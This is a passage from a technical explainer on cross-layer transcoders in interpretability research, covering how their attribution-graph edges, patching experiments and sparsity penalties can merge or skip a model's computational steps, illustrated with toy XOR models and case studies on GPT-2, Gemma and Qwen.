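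In another variant, each feature had a single encoder and wrote the same vector to every later layer. It worked well only after the researchers let each target layer rescale and shift the activations, and even then it was no better than the incremental CLT. A fixed vector may be too restrictive, since a feature's direction changed gradually from layer to layer in the earlier crosscoder experiments. Another proposal is to keep the separate decoders but limit how many layers ahead each feature can write.

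### Training on the final prediction

Another approach keeps the design but changes the training objective, which normally doesn't account for whether an error affects the model's prediction. Ameisen and colleagues suggested that training the replacement model more directly on its final output could reduce the weight of error nodes even if the reconstruction error stayed the same.

Lindsey and colleagues tested a version of this idea on a skip PLT for GPT-2. They ran the model with all the transcoders in place and no error correction, and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its next-token probabilities and the original model's. This divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. They then fine-tuned the transcoders to reduce both the KL divergence and the reconstruction error, with equal weight on each.

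| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Reconstruction error (share of variance) | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

The divergence fell by about 40 percent, but the share of influence lost to error nodes rose slightly, from 0.277 to 0.295. Reducing drift therefore doesn't always reduce lost influence. One likely reason is that training can make errors in different layers cancel each other out. This improves the final prediction, but the graph has a separate error node for each layer, and the replacement score adds up their influence ignoring sign.

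This was one experiment with one design, and Lindsey and colleagues note that a greater weight on reconstruction or another form of end-to-end training might work better. Draye and colleagues tried training on the replacement score itself, but found the results unstable and noisy.

### Differences among CLTs

How a CLT selects its active features also affects the scores. Zhuo and colleagues trained four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base, each with 32,768 features per layer, and scored their graphs on the same 100 prompts. They tested JumpReLU and three other selection rules. Cross-Layer TopK ranks the features of all layers together. Per-Layer TopK keeps the 10 strongest features at each layer. BatchTopK selects features across a batch of tokens during training and uses fixed thresholds afterwards. L0 counts active features across all layers.

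| CLT | L0 | Reconstruction error | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Extra active features probably raised the JumpReLU version's replacement score, so the cleanest comparison is between Per-Layer and Cross-Layer TopK, which have the same L0. Cross-Layer TopK has a replacement score 0.04 higher, although its reconstruction error is only about half a percentage point lower.

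The two scores imply an average of about four steps per walk for both versions, so nearly all of this gain comes from losing less influence at each step. By contrast, in the example graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, moving from PLTs to a CLT seemed to help mainly by reducing the number of steps.

All four versions are CLTs, including Per-Layer TopK, so the experiment doesn't test whether PLTs with the same number of weights would have done as well. Those PLTs could have had 9.75 times as many features per layer. Zhuo and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of Cross-Layer TopK is proportional to the number of features raised to the power −0.16. If PLTs follow the same rule, 9.75 times as many features would reduce their error by about 30 percent, far more than the differences among the four CLTs.

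The poor result for JumpReLU may also be due more to the training than to the method. About 41 percent of its features had stopped activating, compared with about 3 percent for the TopK versions. In the replication on GPT-2, JumpReLU gave the best CLTs, but it needed careful tuning. Small differences between designs are therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers tuned each design equally well.

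### Scores from different projects

Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are well above the scores on Qwen3-8B-Base, even though the CLTs leave a similar share of the variance unexplained (20 to 30 percent). But GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B have 12 and 16 layers, while Qwen3-8B-Base has 36, so influence passes through fewer layers where it could be lost. The higher scores therefore don't show that Draye and colleagues trained better CLTs.

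The choice of prompts also affects the score. Zhuo and colleagues kept only prompts where the model correctly predicted a fairly rare token, was not too certain of it, and could not have copied it from earlier in the text. Copying often produces short, direct paths that lose little influence, so excluding it probably lowers the average score. Ameisen and colleagues also removed easy predictions, but used a different rule. The traced outputs can differ too. Zhuo and colleagues traced only the most likely token, while the circuit-tracer library, which Draye and colleagues use, can include up to ten.

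Comparisons between designs are therefore reliable only within a single project that uses the same model and prompts, and neither of these projects included PLTs. Draye and colleagues did show that a CLT for a small model can be trained with modest compute. Their CLT for Llama 3.2 1B has about a million features and took 17 hours to train on eight H100s.

The compute needed to train CLTs still limits which ones are available for larger models. McDougall and colleagues released skip PLTs for every layer of all five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but CLTs only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models. To reduce the compute needed to train even these CLTs, they started from features of the single-layer transcoders. They went through the layers in order and left out features that closely matched ones they had already chosen, so that the CLTs did not start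 with many copies of the same feature.

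## What does an edge from a cross-layer feature mean?

An attribution graph's path lengths and scores all depend on its edge weights. An edge from a CLT feature combines the effects of everything the feature writes between its own layer and the target's, whereas an edge from a PLT feature describes the effect of what the feature writes at one layer.

### The sum behind an edge

Let the source feature $s$ read at layer $\ell_s$ with activation $z_s$, and let the target feature $t$ read at a later layer $\ell_t$. Ameisen and colleagues define the weight of the edge between them as

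$$g_{ts} = z_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_\ell\, e_t.$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector that the source writes to the MLP output of layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_\ell$ maps a vector at that MLP output to its effect on the target's input, added up over all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum over $\ell$ stops one layer before the target's because the target reads the residual stream before its own layer's MLP adds to it.

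If we ignore normalisation, $J_\ell$ drops out when both features are at the same token position and attention isn't involved. The weight is then the source's activation times the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors.

For a PLT, the sum has a single term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies PLTs to models that process both pictures and text, so it builds each edge from one decoder vector, the frozen matrix and the target's encoder. Studies that use CLTs, such as *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), need the full sum over layers.

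This changes what counts as a direct effect, because $J_\ell$ leaves out every route through a later MLP. If a later MLP responds to what the source wrote, a PLT graph represents the response with that layer's features, which have their own nodes and edges. In a CLT graph, the source's decoder vector for that layer can contain the response, so an edge from the source may include an effect that passed through a later MLP in the original model.

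The part of the weight that doesn't depend on attention or activations is the same on every prompt, so a large value doesn't mean that the two features ever interact. Ameisen and colleagues sampled features from the CLT for their 18-layer model and looked at the largest positive weights between them. A considerable share of these weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Attribution graphs avoid this problem because they include only features active on the prompt.

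### Opposing writes

Suppose a source feature with an activation of 2 reads at layer 4, and its target reads at layer 7. The source writes to the MLP outputs of layers 4, 5 and 6, with the following effects on the target's input.

| Layer of the write | Effect per unit of activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Whole edge | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The graph shows only an edge of 0.6. Removing just the writes to layers 4 and 5 would lower the target's input by 1.8, and removing just the write to layer 6 would raise it by 1.2. A small edge can therefore be the sum of large effects that oppose each other.

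Cancellation also affects the graph scores. If three PLT features made the same contributions, each would have its own edge. The scores ignore signs, so these edges would count as 1.0 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 3.0, while the CLT's edge counts as 0.6. If the absolute weights of the target's other inputs add up to 2.4, the three PLT features supply 56 percent of its input and the CLT feature supplies 20 percent. Pruning is then more likely to remove the CLT feature, even though its net effect on the target is the same. It is unclear how common such cancellation is in trained CLTs.

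Edges to an output work the same way, except that the sum runs to the last layer. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, shows that such sums can be hard to interpret. Goodfire trained a CLT for the smallest GPT-2 and gave the model the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which it should complete with a later year. To find which years a feature promotes, the researchers added up all its decoder vectors and compared the sum with each year's output vector.

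In ordinary text, one influential feature from layer 8 was most active just before the larger years in a passage. But its summed decoder vector mainly promoted years above 60, largely regardless of the year in the prompt. Goodfire could not explain the mismatch. One possible reason is that the sum leaves out the feature's effects on other features. Goodfire also cautions that the technique may not carry over to CLT features, because others developed it for neurons, which write a single vector.

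### What a later write stands for

Researchers can split any edge into its terms, as in the table above, to see at which layer the replacement model makes each contribution. But the terms don't show how the original model produced the same effect.

Two different models could produce the −1.2 at layer 6. In the first, the MLPs of layers 4, 5 and 6 all respond to a signal that was in the stream before layer 4, so the layer 6 MLP would write its −1.2 even if the other two wrote nothing. In the second, the layer 6 MLP responds to what layers 4 and 5 have written and cancels two thirds of it.

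A feature that reads at layer 4 can predict the −1.2 equally well in both models, provided that the signal always has the same consequences in the training data. The CLT and the edge could therefore be identical for both models. But if a researcher removed what layers 4 and 5 wrote, the target's input would fall by 1.8 in the first model and by only 0.6 in the second, because there the −1.2 would disappear as well.

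In the first model, the CLT feature correctly merges three parallel responses to one signal. In the second, it leaves out layer 6's dependence on layers 4 and 5, which can skip a step if layer 6 computes something new.

### How training divides the credit

Even the size of a contribution may reflect the training objective more than the model. Suppose feature F reads at layer 2, feature G reads at layer 5, and the two always have the same activation. Both can write to the MLP output of layer 6, which has to contain a certain vector of length 1. If F writes a share $\alpha$ of this vector and G writes the rest, every value of $\alpha$ gives the same reconstruction, so the reconstruction error can't determine the split.

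That leaves the sparsity penalty. For weak activations, where tanh is nearly a straight line, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the two features' combined decoder lengths. If F's other decoder vectors have a combined length of 3 and G's a combined length of 1, this sum is

$$\sqrt{3^2+\alpha^2}+\sqrt{1^2+(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

The penalty is 4.41 if G writes the whole vector and 4.16 if F does, and it is lowest, at 4.12, when $\alpha = 0.75$. So training would tend to give F three quarters of the credit only because F already writes longer vectors to other layers. For strong activations, tanh has levelled off and the penalty hardly depends on $\alpha$, so the split may be a matter of chance.

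If F takes over everything that G writes, the penalty never increases and usually falls. The graph would then contain only F, the feature at layer 2. G could not replace F, because it reads from a later layer and so cannot write to layers 2, 3 and 4. When features at two depths carry the same information, the objective therefore favours the earlier one, regardless of which layer computed that information in the original model.

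The split is even less determined in CLTs trained without a sparsity penalty. For instance, Chatzoudis and colleagues trained some of their CLTs for CLIP by keeping the 128 strongest features at each layer and added no further penalty. If both F and G are among those features, the training objective does not favour one value of $\alpha$ over another.

### Changing a feature in the original model

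When researchers test an edge by changing the source feature in the original model, a PLT feature has only one write to change. For a CLT feature, the obvious method is to add its decoder vectors to the residual stream at every layer as the model runs. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this can count the feature's effect twice, because the original MLPs are still running and respond to whatever the researcher added at earlier layers. If a later decoder vector represents such a response, the model produces the response itself and the researcher then adds it again.

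Double counting can reverse the sign of an effect. In the example with an edge of 0.6, doubling the source's activation should raise the target's input by 0.6. Suppose the researcher adds the three contributions to the second model, in which layer 6 cancels two thirds of what layers 4 and 5 write. The additions at layers 4 and 5 raise the target's input by 1.8. The MLP of layer 6 then lowers it by 1.2, and the researcher's addition at layer 6 lowers it by another 1.2, so the input falls by 0.6 overall.

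#### Constrained patching

Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting with a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and calculate in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed. They then fix the outputs at these values and let the model run freely from the end of the range. They keep the attention patterns from the original run. Because the MLP outputs are fixed, no MLP inside the range can respond to the change and add its effect a second time.

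The result depends on where the range ends. The next table shows how removing the source feature with constrained patching would change the target's input in each of the two models.

| Layers in the range | Layer 6 acts independently | Layer 6 responds to layers 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.33 |
| 4 to 5 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| 4 to 6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

With the longest range, the change matches the edge in both models, because the researcher has imposed all three changes directly. This experiment would seem to confirm the edge whether or not layer 6 depends on the earlier layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments are almost guaranteed to confirm direct edges, and fully guaranteed to when the range extends to the target's layer.

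If a graph has feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the probability of a token, then suppressing A weakens B almost automatically. The real test is whether C and the token's probability also fall, because that depends on the original model.

One case study uses the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for the word "Digital" activate features that promote a D in the right position, and these contribute to features for "DA" and to the output. Suppressing the "Digital" features weakened the features for the letter D, which the method nearly guarantees. It also weakened the "DA" features, which is better evidence for the graph.

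A longer range includes more of the layers a feature writes to but blocks more of the feature's knock-on effects. With a range from layer 1 to layer 5, a change in a feature at layer 3 can't have knock-on effects on the MLP outputs at layers 4 and 5, because those are fixed. In the "DAG" example, the features for "Analytics" act on the output mainly through features at layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features to level off as the end of the range approached layer 13, then shrink as the range extended further and froze those later features.

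For each group of features in these case studies, the researchers used the range that suppressed the output most. This choice favours large effects, so the results are better evidence that a connection exists than of how strong it is. But setting a feature to zero often did not change the model's prediction, and the researchers had to set it to a negative multiple of its original activation. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

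#### Iterative patching

Another method, iterative patching, allows knock-on effects inside the range. After changing a feature, the researchers recalculate the CLT features that read at the following layers, one layer at a time. At the end of the range, they put the resulting residual stream back into the original model.

Iterative patching captures more of a feature's total effect, but the responses inside the range come from the CLT, not the original MLPs. If the CLT has the wrong mechanism, the experiment reproduces the mistake. Errors can also grow as the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the altered stream. The choice of range also matters, because the original model's responses begin only after the range ends. For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues consider iterative patching less suitable for testing a graph.

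### How much the correlation of 0.72 shows

Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching on 20 prompts to measure the rank correlation of 0.72 between a graph's influence values and the effects of switching features off. For a source feature that reads at layer $i$, they used the range from $i$ to $i+2$, a choice they call arbitrary. They divided the change in each later feature by its original activation and took the absolute value, because influence is unsigned.

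For targets up to layer $i+3$, this range includes every write through which the source can affect the target directly, so the direct part of the effect is close to automatic. For more distant targets, the MLPs after layer $i+2$ run freely, and the experiment does not remove the source feature's writes to those layers in the replacement model. The original MLPs stop producing these later outputs only if the outputs depended on the earlier ones.

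Distant pairs therefore test what the later writes stand for, and a high correlation among them would be good evidence that the graph has the right dependencies. But the figure of 0.72 combines near and distant pairs. Ameisen and colleagues also plotted the individual pairs for three prompts, and few pairs had a large influence and no measured effect, or a small influence and a large effect.

Ignoring signs also makes the test lenient. If a target fell by 0.6 when the graph predicted a rise of 0.6, as in the example of double counting, this would count as agreement.

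### Do cross-layer writes show which layers matter?

Some studies use CLTs to decide which layers of the original model matter. Chatzoudis and colleagues did this for CLIP. Let $c_{i\to j}$ be the sum of everything that features reading at layer $i$ write to the MLP output of layer $j$, and let $\hat{y}_j$ be the complete reconstruction of that output. The contribution score of layer $i$ is the average over tokens and images of

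$$\frac{c_{i\to j}\cdot \hat{y}_j}{\|\hat{y}_j\|^2}.$$

The scores for each target layer add up to 1, and a negative score means that a layer's contribution partly opposes the total. In the reconstruction of the last MLP's output for the class token, several early layers scored at least as high as the last layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues conclude that the class token's final representation combines information built up over many layers.

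The scores were tested by ranking the 12 layers for each image and removing some of the contributions from the reconstruction of the last MLP's output. The result then replaced the true output in CLIP. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly when this was done for all tokens.

| Dataset | All contributions | Without the highest-scoring layer | Only the four highest-scoring layers |
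|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.31 | 59.68 | 59.96 |
| COCO | 43.26 | 42.98 | 43.02 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.54 | 74.94 | 80.56 |

On ImageNet-100, the scores clearly identify the contributions that matter. Removing the top layer lowered performance by 5.6 points, while removing the eight lowest-scoring layers did not lower it at all. On the other two datasets, the two removals had similar effects.

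But the experiment only removes terms from the CLT's reconstruction. All the earlier layers of CLIP still run as usual, so the experiment can't show how much the last MLP depends on any of them. In the original model, the last MLP reads only the stream that enters it, so any information from earlier layers has to pass through that stream. A high score for layer 3 means that the CLT predicts part of the last MLP's output from the stream at layer 3. It doesn't show that the later layers left this information unchanged. It also isn't evidence that layer 3's MLP contributed to that output, because the layer's features read the stream before its MLP writes to it.

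Early layers may also get part of their score from the class token, which starts as the same vector for every image. An early feature could activate on that vector and write the part of the last MLP's output that is common to all images. The early layer would then get a high score without using any information about the picture. One way to test a layer's importance would be to disable its MLP in the original model and compare the loss in accuracy with the layer's score.

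*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* also draws conclusions about depth. A linear probe detects a concept, such as toxicity, along one direction in the residual stream. The study uses CLTs to trace which features produce a probe's score. According to the study, CLTs make it possible to distinguish new features from ones carried forward from earlier layers. In Gemma 2 2B, two features at the first layer accounted for much of the toxicity probe's score. One responds to insults about intelligence, the other to strong expletives and slurs. The study describes the toxicity circuit as concentrated and based on individual words.

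Independent evidence supports this interpretation. Probes on the original model's stream can already detect toxicity at early layers. Their training data consists of toxic sentences and polite rewrites, which often differ in their offensive words. Yet the probe's score rises most steeply at layer 22 of 26. Later layers may amplify the signal from the offensive words, or they may use it to compute something further, such as whether an insult is quoted or direct. In either case, if the result was predictable from the words in the CLT's training data, the CLT could attribute it to first-layer features.

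The study also removed the features that appeared in the probe's graph but not in the graph for the next token. The average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the model's next token never changed. This is evidence that the features matter as a group, but not that the first layer did the later layers' computation.

The same study finds that, from the early middle layers onward, the graphs for a probe at neighbouring layers share about 90 percent of the features that appear in at least one of them. It interprets this as a stable core that later layers refine. But a CLT would tend to produce this overlap even if later MLPs did new work, because early features can supply the outputs of those MLPs.

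#### Decoder lengths

The length of a feature's decoder vectors is an even less direct guide. In the edge formula, a long decoder vector contributes nothing if it ends up at right angles to the target's encoder vector, and a short one can dominate the sum if it is closely aligned with it.

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, found a large gap in crosscoders between the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors and how much the feature actually depends on each layer. They trained crosscoders on the residual stream at eight middle layers of four language models and measured in two ways how evenly each feature is spread over the layers. Both measures take one value per layer and divide the sum of the eight values by the largest, which gives 1 if a single layer has all the weight and 8 if all layers have equal weight. The first measure uses the lengths of the feature's decoder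 vectors, and the second uses the change in the feature's activation when the researchers set one layer's input to the crosscoder to zero.

In Pythia-410M, the average was above 7 by decoder length but only about 2 by dependence, so features that seemed to belong to nearly all the layers had activations that depended on about two. Demou and colleagues point out that the reconstruction error is a sum over layers, so nothing in it links a feature's weights at one layer with those at another. They tied the weights together and randomly hid 5 percent of the layer inputs during training, which roughly doubled the average dependence. Some features still scored high by decoder length and low by dependence. In a version for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for digits scored 5.8 by decoder length and 1.0 by dependence, while a feature for US states and cities scored 6.7 and 6.9.

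These numbers don't apply to CLTs. A CLT feature reads only one layer, so its dependence score would always be 1. Long decoder vectors are also less surprising in a crosscoder, because the residual stream carries a digit signal forward automatically and the feature has to help reconstruct it at every later layer. A CLT reconstructs each layer's MLP output, which doesn't carry earlier signals forward by itself, so a long decoder vector for a later layer shows that the feature helps predict what that layer's MLP writes.

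Most features in the CLTs that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined write mainly to later layers, but a feature's decoder lengths don't show whether the later MLPs respond to the signal the feature read or to something the layers in between computed from it.

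## Can a cross-layer transcoder skip steps that the model takes?

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can skip steps, at least in a very small model. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) set the weights of such a model by hand and trained a CLT on it. The CLT reproduced every output but left out the second of the model's two steps. They also found signs of the same problem in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, although nobody knows the true steps in those models. However, a CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku kept the middle step of a simple inference, and researchers using other methods have found the same step in other models.

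### Shared work and successive steps

When a CLT feature writes to several layers, the original model's MLPs in those layers may be building one feature together. In that case, each MLP reads information that was in the residual stream before any of them wrote to it, and adds part of the same signal. Removing one MLP's output would not stop the others from adding their parts, so a single CLT feature describes the computation accurately as well as briefly.

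Alternatively, the layers may work in sequence, with a later layer using an intermediate result from an earlier one. For instance, one layer might infer Texas from "Dallas", and a later one might infer Austin from Texas. Removing the representation of Texas would then change the answer. An accurate description needs a feature for Texas, with an edge leading into it and another leading out.

Amplification is an intermediate case. Each layer depends on what the previous layer wrote but only adds more of it, so merging the layers hides that dependence but no new concept. A skipped step is a more serious loss. If A produces B and B produces C, the CLT may read A and write both B and C. The graph then has an edge from A to C, and B appears to play no part in producing C.

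### A toy model with known steps

The model that Lange and colleagues built computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each of the four inputs is +1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, so the whole expression is true when a differs from b and c differs from d. The model has two layers, numbered 0 and 1, each with an MLP and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

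$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

Layer 1 has one neuron, which reads their outputs:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If a is true and b is false, e is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The 16 possible inputs fall into four groups.

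| a XOR b | c XOR d | Number of inputs | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True | False | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| False | True | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False | False | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the nine values, from a to i, has its own direction in the residual stream, so layer 1 computes a new result from what layer 0 wrote rather than strengthening it.

Lange and colleagues recorded the inputs and outputs of both MLPs on all 16 inputs and trained a JumpReLU CLT with 32 features per layer. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT reconstructed both MLPs perfectly using about two active features per input, all of them at layer 0. Its layer 1 features never activated, so it lost the model's second step. PLTs trained on the same data also reconstructed both MLPs perfectly, but they kept the second step. Their layer 1 features read only the directions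 of e, f, g and h, and activated only when the whole expression was true.

The CLT's layer 0 works as a lookup table. Four of its features correspond to the four inputs that make the expression true, and they write the intermediate values and the final result directly. Four more detect that one of the XORs is false and cancel the matching intermediate values. The other 24 features are unused.

A simplified version shows why one layer is enough. The feature

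$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

equals 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, because 4 − 3 = 1. For every other input the sum before subtracting 3 is at most 2, so the feature is 0. Three similar features with other signs cover the remaining true cases, and the four together give the correct i for all 16 inputs. None of them needs e, f, g or h.

Ameisen and colleagues had hoped to limit this kind of error by training CLTs to reconstruct every layer's output, not just the final prediction. In the toy model, the CLT reconstructed every layer's output perfectly but still skipped a step.

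### Does it matter if the outputs agree?

The explanation's predictions match the model's outputs only for inputs in the training data, and only as long as nobody intervenes on the model, so this agreement doesn't make the explanation good enough.

Suppose a is true, b is false, and c and d are true. Then e is 1, the other intermediate values are 0, and i is 0. If a researcher adds 1 to g after layer 0, the original neuron in layer 1 receives 2 and outputs 1. The lookup table's features have already read a, b, c and d, which have not changed, so the table still outputs 0. A PLT that copies the original neuron would output 1.

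An unusual input can have the same effect. Suppose a and b are equal, c is 2, and d is −1. In the original model, g is 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so i is 1. In the simplified table, the largest sum before subtracting 3 is 3, so every feature is 0. The two procedures therefore disagree on this input, although they agree on all 16 of the usual ones.

Some people would care about a skipped step only if it leads to wrong predictions such as these. On a stricter view, even perfect agreement with the model would not be enough, because different procedures can give the same answer to every question. Long multiplication and repeated addition, for example, always produce the same product but go through different intermediate numbers. Lange and colleagues care about the steps for a practical reason. Researchers may want to know whether a model works out a maths problem or recalls the answer, and they can't find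 out with a method that turns calculations into lookups.

### Why training favours the shortcut

The sparsity penalty gives the transcoder an incentive to skip steps, because it uses the length of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. At equal activations, one feature that writes $N$ vectors of length 1 counts as $\sqrt{N}$ before the tanh, while $N$ features that write one such vector each together count as $N$. For $N = 4$, the single feature counts as 2 and the four separate features count as 4.

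Each further vector also adds less to the combined length. The first adds 1, the second 0.41, the third 0.32 and the fourth 0.27. Once an early feature is active, using it for one more layer increases the penalty much less than activating a new feature there.

The tanh increases this advantage for features that are clearly active. In the next table, strength is the activation multiplied by the penalty constant $c$.

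| Strength | One feature writing to four layers | Four features writing to one layer each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 3.05 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.98 | 4.0 |

Extra decoder vectors add no penalty when a feature activates strongly. In CLTs that keep a fixed number of features and have no penalty, this is true at any activation strength. The selection rule that Zhuo and colleagues use even favours extra decoder vectors, because a longer combined decoder raises a feature's rank.

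If an early feature can predict the outputs of four layers, the saving is the same whether those layers repeat one signal or carry out four successive steps. Lange and colleagues therefore describe the training objective as indifferent to faithfulness.

But an early feature can't always do this. Shallow networks can approximate deep ones, but they often need many more units. If the toy model combined $k$ XORs instead of two, the layered version would need $2k+1$ neurons, while a lookup table of the kind above would need $2^k$ features for the true cases alone.

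| XORs combined | Neurons in the layered version | Features for the true cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 21 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 41 | 1,048,576 |

The sparsity penalty does not prevent such a table, because only one of these features is active at a time. Having too few features would prevent it, but the toy CLT had 32 features at each layer for 16 possible inputs, enough to give every input its own feature. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be impossible with realistic inputs, which would force a CLT to learn the intermediate steps.

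But a table needs to cover only the combinations that are common in the training data, and a large CLT has millions of features. Tables do appear when there are few combinations. Ameisen and colleagues' CLT for Haiku adds two numbers using features for particular pairs of final digits, such as 6 and 9, which promote answers ending in 5. There are only 55 such pairs if order doesn't matter. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey and colleagues contrast features of this kind with separate evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by a trigonometric method. They warn that a transcoder can match a model on each prompt without reflecting the structure the model uses across all of them.

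### Where the active features are in real models

If CLTs move later computations into early features, the early layers should have more active features than the late ones. Lange and colleagues tested this on the smallest GPT-2. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on 100 million tokens, with about 10,000 features per layer and an L0 of roughly 12 to 15 per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few.

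In the PLTs, the number was similar at every layer. Lange and colleagues trained all the PLTs together with a single summed loss, to match the CLT's training in this respect. This makes it unlikely that GPT-2's first layer simply needs more features than the others.

Lange and colleagues then compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B, using a public CLT and Google's public PLTs. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised texts, sentences written for the experiment and random sentences from the internet. The paper gives the number of prompts as 60 in the text but 45 in a figure caption. For each graph, they added up the positive contributions to the most likely next token, layer by layer. The running total rose roughly in a straight line from the first layer to the last with the PLTs, whereas nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1 with the CLT.

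Skipped steps would explain both results, but so would legitimate merging. If a word's identity matters throughout the model, one CLT feature at layer 0 can supply it to every layer, so the later layers need no copies. The measure used for Gemma also favours early CLT features, because they write to the most layers and their edges to the output add up those writes. The two sets of transcoders came from different teams, so other differences in training may also have contributed.

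CLTs for other models look less lopsided. Ameisen and colleagues report that some of their features write mainly to one or a few layers, some write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between. In the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, the number of active features per token peaks at 14.4 in layer 16. From layer 5 to layer 27, this number has a correlation of 0.85 with how hard each layer is to reconstruct.

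Their JumpReLU version also peaks at layer 16, although its number of active features varies much more, from 1.35 to 28.5 per layer. Its penalty depends only on the number of active features, so writing to extra layers adds no penalty. If unpenalized decoder vectors were enough to move most of the computation into the first layers, that should happen in this CLT.

The first and last layers fit Lange and colleagues' argument better. Layer 3 of the main CLT has 13.8 active features, nearly as many as the peak, although the first layers are easy to reconstruct. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the low penalty for writing from early layers to later ones. The last layers have few active features, although most of these layers are not easy to reconstruct. When every layer has 10 active features, about 25 percent of the variance in the last layers remains unexplained, except in the final layer,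 where less than 4 percent does.

We can't tell directly from the number of active features whether a step is missing. A CLT could have plenty of features in the middle layers and still leave out an important step. But if the last few MLPs of Qwen compute something new, this CLT has little room to represent it with features in those layers.

### Two explanations of a software licence

The clearest disagreement between CLTs and PLTs in a real model involves late layers. Lange and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" in the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", which comes from the MIT licence, a short legal text that accompanies much software.

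The PLTs' graph has two important groups of late features at the word "or". One promotes all forms of "sell", including "sold", "selling" and "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". Together they raise the probability of "sell" to almost 100 percent. The verb group gets its input from the verbs earlier in the list and from features for legal and software text. The "sell" group gets direct input from words typical of the licence, and these connections may be the memorised part. On this account, Gemma applies general rules of grammar even here, and memory only corrects the result.

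The CLT's graph also has a feature that promotes "sell" and one that is active on exactly the commas in this list of verbs. Both get most of their input from features at layers 0 and 1, which identify individual tokens or are active nearly everywhere. Lange and colleagues found no counterpart to the group for present-tense verbs. The natural reading of this graph is that Gemma has memorised the whole passage.

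To check that the verb group was not specific to the licence, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without them. The features were active in the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the prompts without them. When the researchers suppressed the features on the licence, Gemma predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same features were active on a licence the researchers made up, and suppressing them there shifted the predictions to words like "publishing" and "licensing".

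Lange and colleagues argue that a CLT could reasonably merge the verb group into a feature for the MIT licence if the group were active only on that licence. But the group is also active on other lists, so merging it removes a general step that Gemma seems to use.

The interventions are limited evidence that Gemma computes this step separately. The suppressed features are at layers 22 and 25 (the last layer) and promote present-tense verbs almost directly, so suppressing them would favour other verb forms whether or not the step is separate. The CLT may also have just happened to miss a single feature. Any transcoder has gaps, and one example can't show that cross-layer writing caused this one.

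#### Could the PLTs be wrong?

Gemma may have memorised the passage. If so, the CLT is accurate and the PLTs show a step that the model doesn't take. Lange and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, because nobody knows the true computation.

A different kind of toy model shows that PLTs can also misrepresent what a model does. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, used a one-layer model that computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. In the transcoder's training data, 5 percent of the examples were the same list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned a feature for this list that wrote all three outputs at once. Transcoders are trained to use few active features, and this one did the job of three, so the transcoder memorised an example that the original model handled by its general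 rule.

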